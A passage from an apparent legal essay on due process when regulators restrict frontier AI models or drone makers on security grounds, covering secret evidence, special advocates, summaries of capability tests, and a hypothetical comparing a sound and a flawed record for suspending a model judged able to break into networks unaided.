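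DJI lost its separate claim to a fair procedure, partly because it still holds 90 percent of the world market for consumer drones and so could not show that the listing had largely shut it out of business. The D.C. Circuit was similarly sceptical about the harm to Anthropic's reputation, because the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion. Commercial success may count against frontier developers in this way, even though a mistaken restriction does more harm when a product has more users.

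In Britain, a court can hear secret evidence in a closed session without the company present. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate argues on the company's behalf, but generally cannot discuss the secret material with it. In Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (2009), the House of Lords held that a terrorism suspect under a control order must be told enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. A company might be entitled to less, because its liberty is not at stake. The EU's Court of Justice took a related approach to sanctions in its second Kadi ruling (2013). If security prevents disclosure, the court looks for a substitute such as a summary, and it disregards any evidence that the authorities will not show even to the judges.

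Summaries would work unusually well for capability tests. A regulator could give the company most of the details that McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report, along with any hints the model received, and withhold only the prompts, the exploit and the identity of any classified target. The company could then object that the tested version was obsolete, or that one of the hints revealed the answer.

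A protected witness's evidence is harder to summarise without revealing who the witness is. If only three people watched the test, its date alone might identify the witness. Often the best solution is to use the witness's letter only to justify a demand for logs, and then base the restriction on the logs, which the company already has. If the company refuses to hand them over, the regulator may have to rely on the witness, and the judge should then read the full statement in private and consider whether the witness had a grudge.

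### One determination, two records

Suppose a statute lets a regulator suspend a model for up to 60 days if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the model can break into a corporate network without human help. The regulator receives the tester's letter and suspends the model. The table gives two versions of what the regulator did in between.

| What the court examines | A record that should survive | A record that should fail |
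|---|---|---|
| The legal test | States that "can" means at least one unaided success, and why the evidence points to one | Calls the model "unacceptably dangerous" |
| Inquiry | Questions the tester and, separately, a second engineer who watched the attack; asks the company for all attempts and offers to read the logs on its premises | Contacts neither the tester nor the company |
| The company's answer | Ten failed attempts, and an unexplained refusal to list any others | None, because nobody asked |
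| Reasons | Explains that ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 31 percent, and lists what is still unknown | Two sentences; government lawyers later cite a benchmark published after the order |
| Measure | No release and no internet access for 30 days, with an agreed retest | No use of any kind for 60 days |
| Chance to respond | 48 hours to comment on a draft without the witnesses' names | None, and no explanation of the urgency |
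| Secret material | The judge receives both full statements | The judge receives a page that is mostly blacked out |

The company could challenge the first record by arguing that nobody outside it has tested the model and that both witnesses watched the same run. Both criticisms are fair and would carry more weight in the EU if designation does require a finding to be more likely true than not. Under a standard of reasonable belief, two specific first-hand accounts and an unexplained refusal should be enough to justify a short, narrow restriction. The regulator asked for the missing evidence and dealt honestly with the evidence against its conclusion.

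Suppose the logs emerge during the lawsuit and show that an engineer had given the model a password. The suspension was still lawful when the regulator imposed it, because neither witness knew about the password and the company did not mention it in the 48 hours it had to respond. The regulator should now lift the order, and a court could require it to if it refused.

In the second version, suppose tests a month later show the model breaking into the network unaided in 4 of 10 attempts. The regulator was right about the model but should still lose, because later results cannot supply grounds it lacked when it made the decision. It had one unverified letter, asked no questions, applied a test that is not in the statute and chose the harshest measure available.

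If the regulator loses in court, the model may not go back into use. The court might leave the order in place while the regulator repeats the process properly, as happened in Hesai's case. The regulator could also make a new decision based on the 4 successes in 10. The Pentagon similarly published a new list, with new reasons for including DJI, while the company's appeal was pending.
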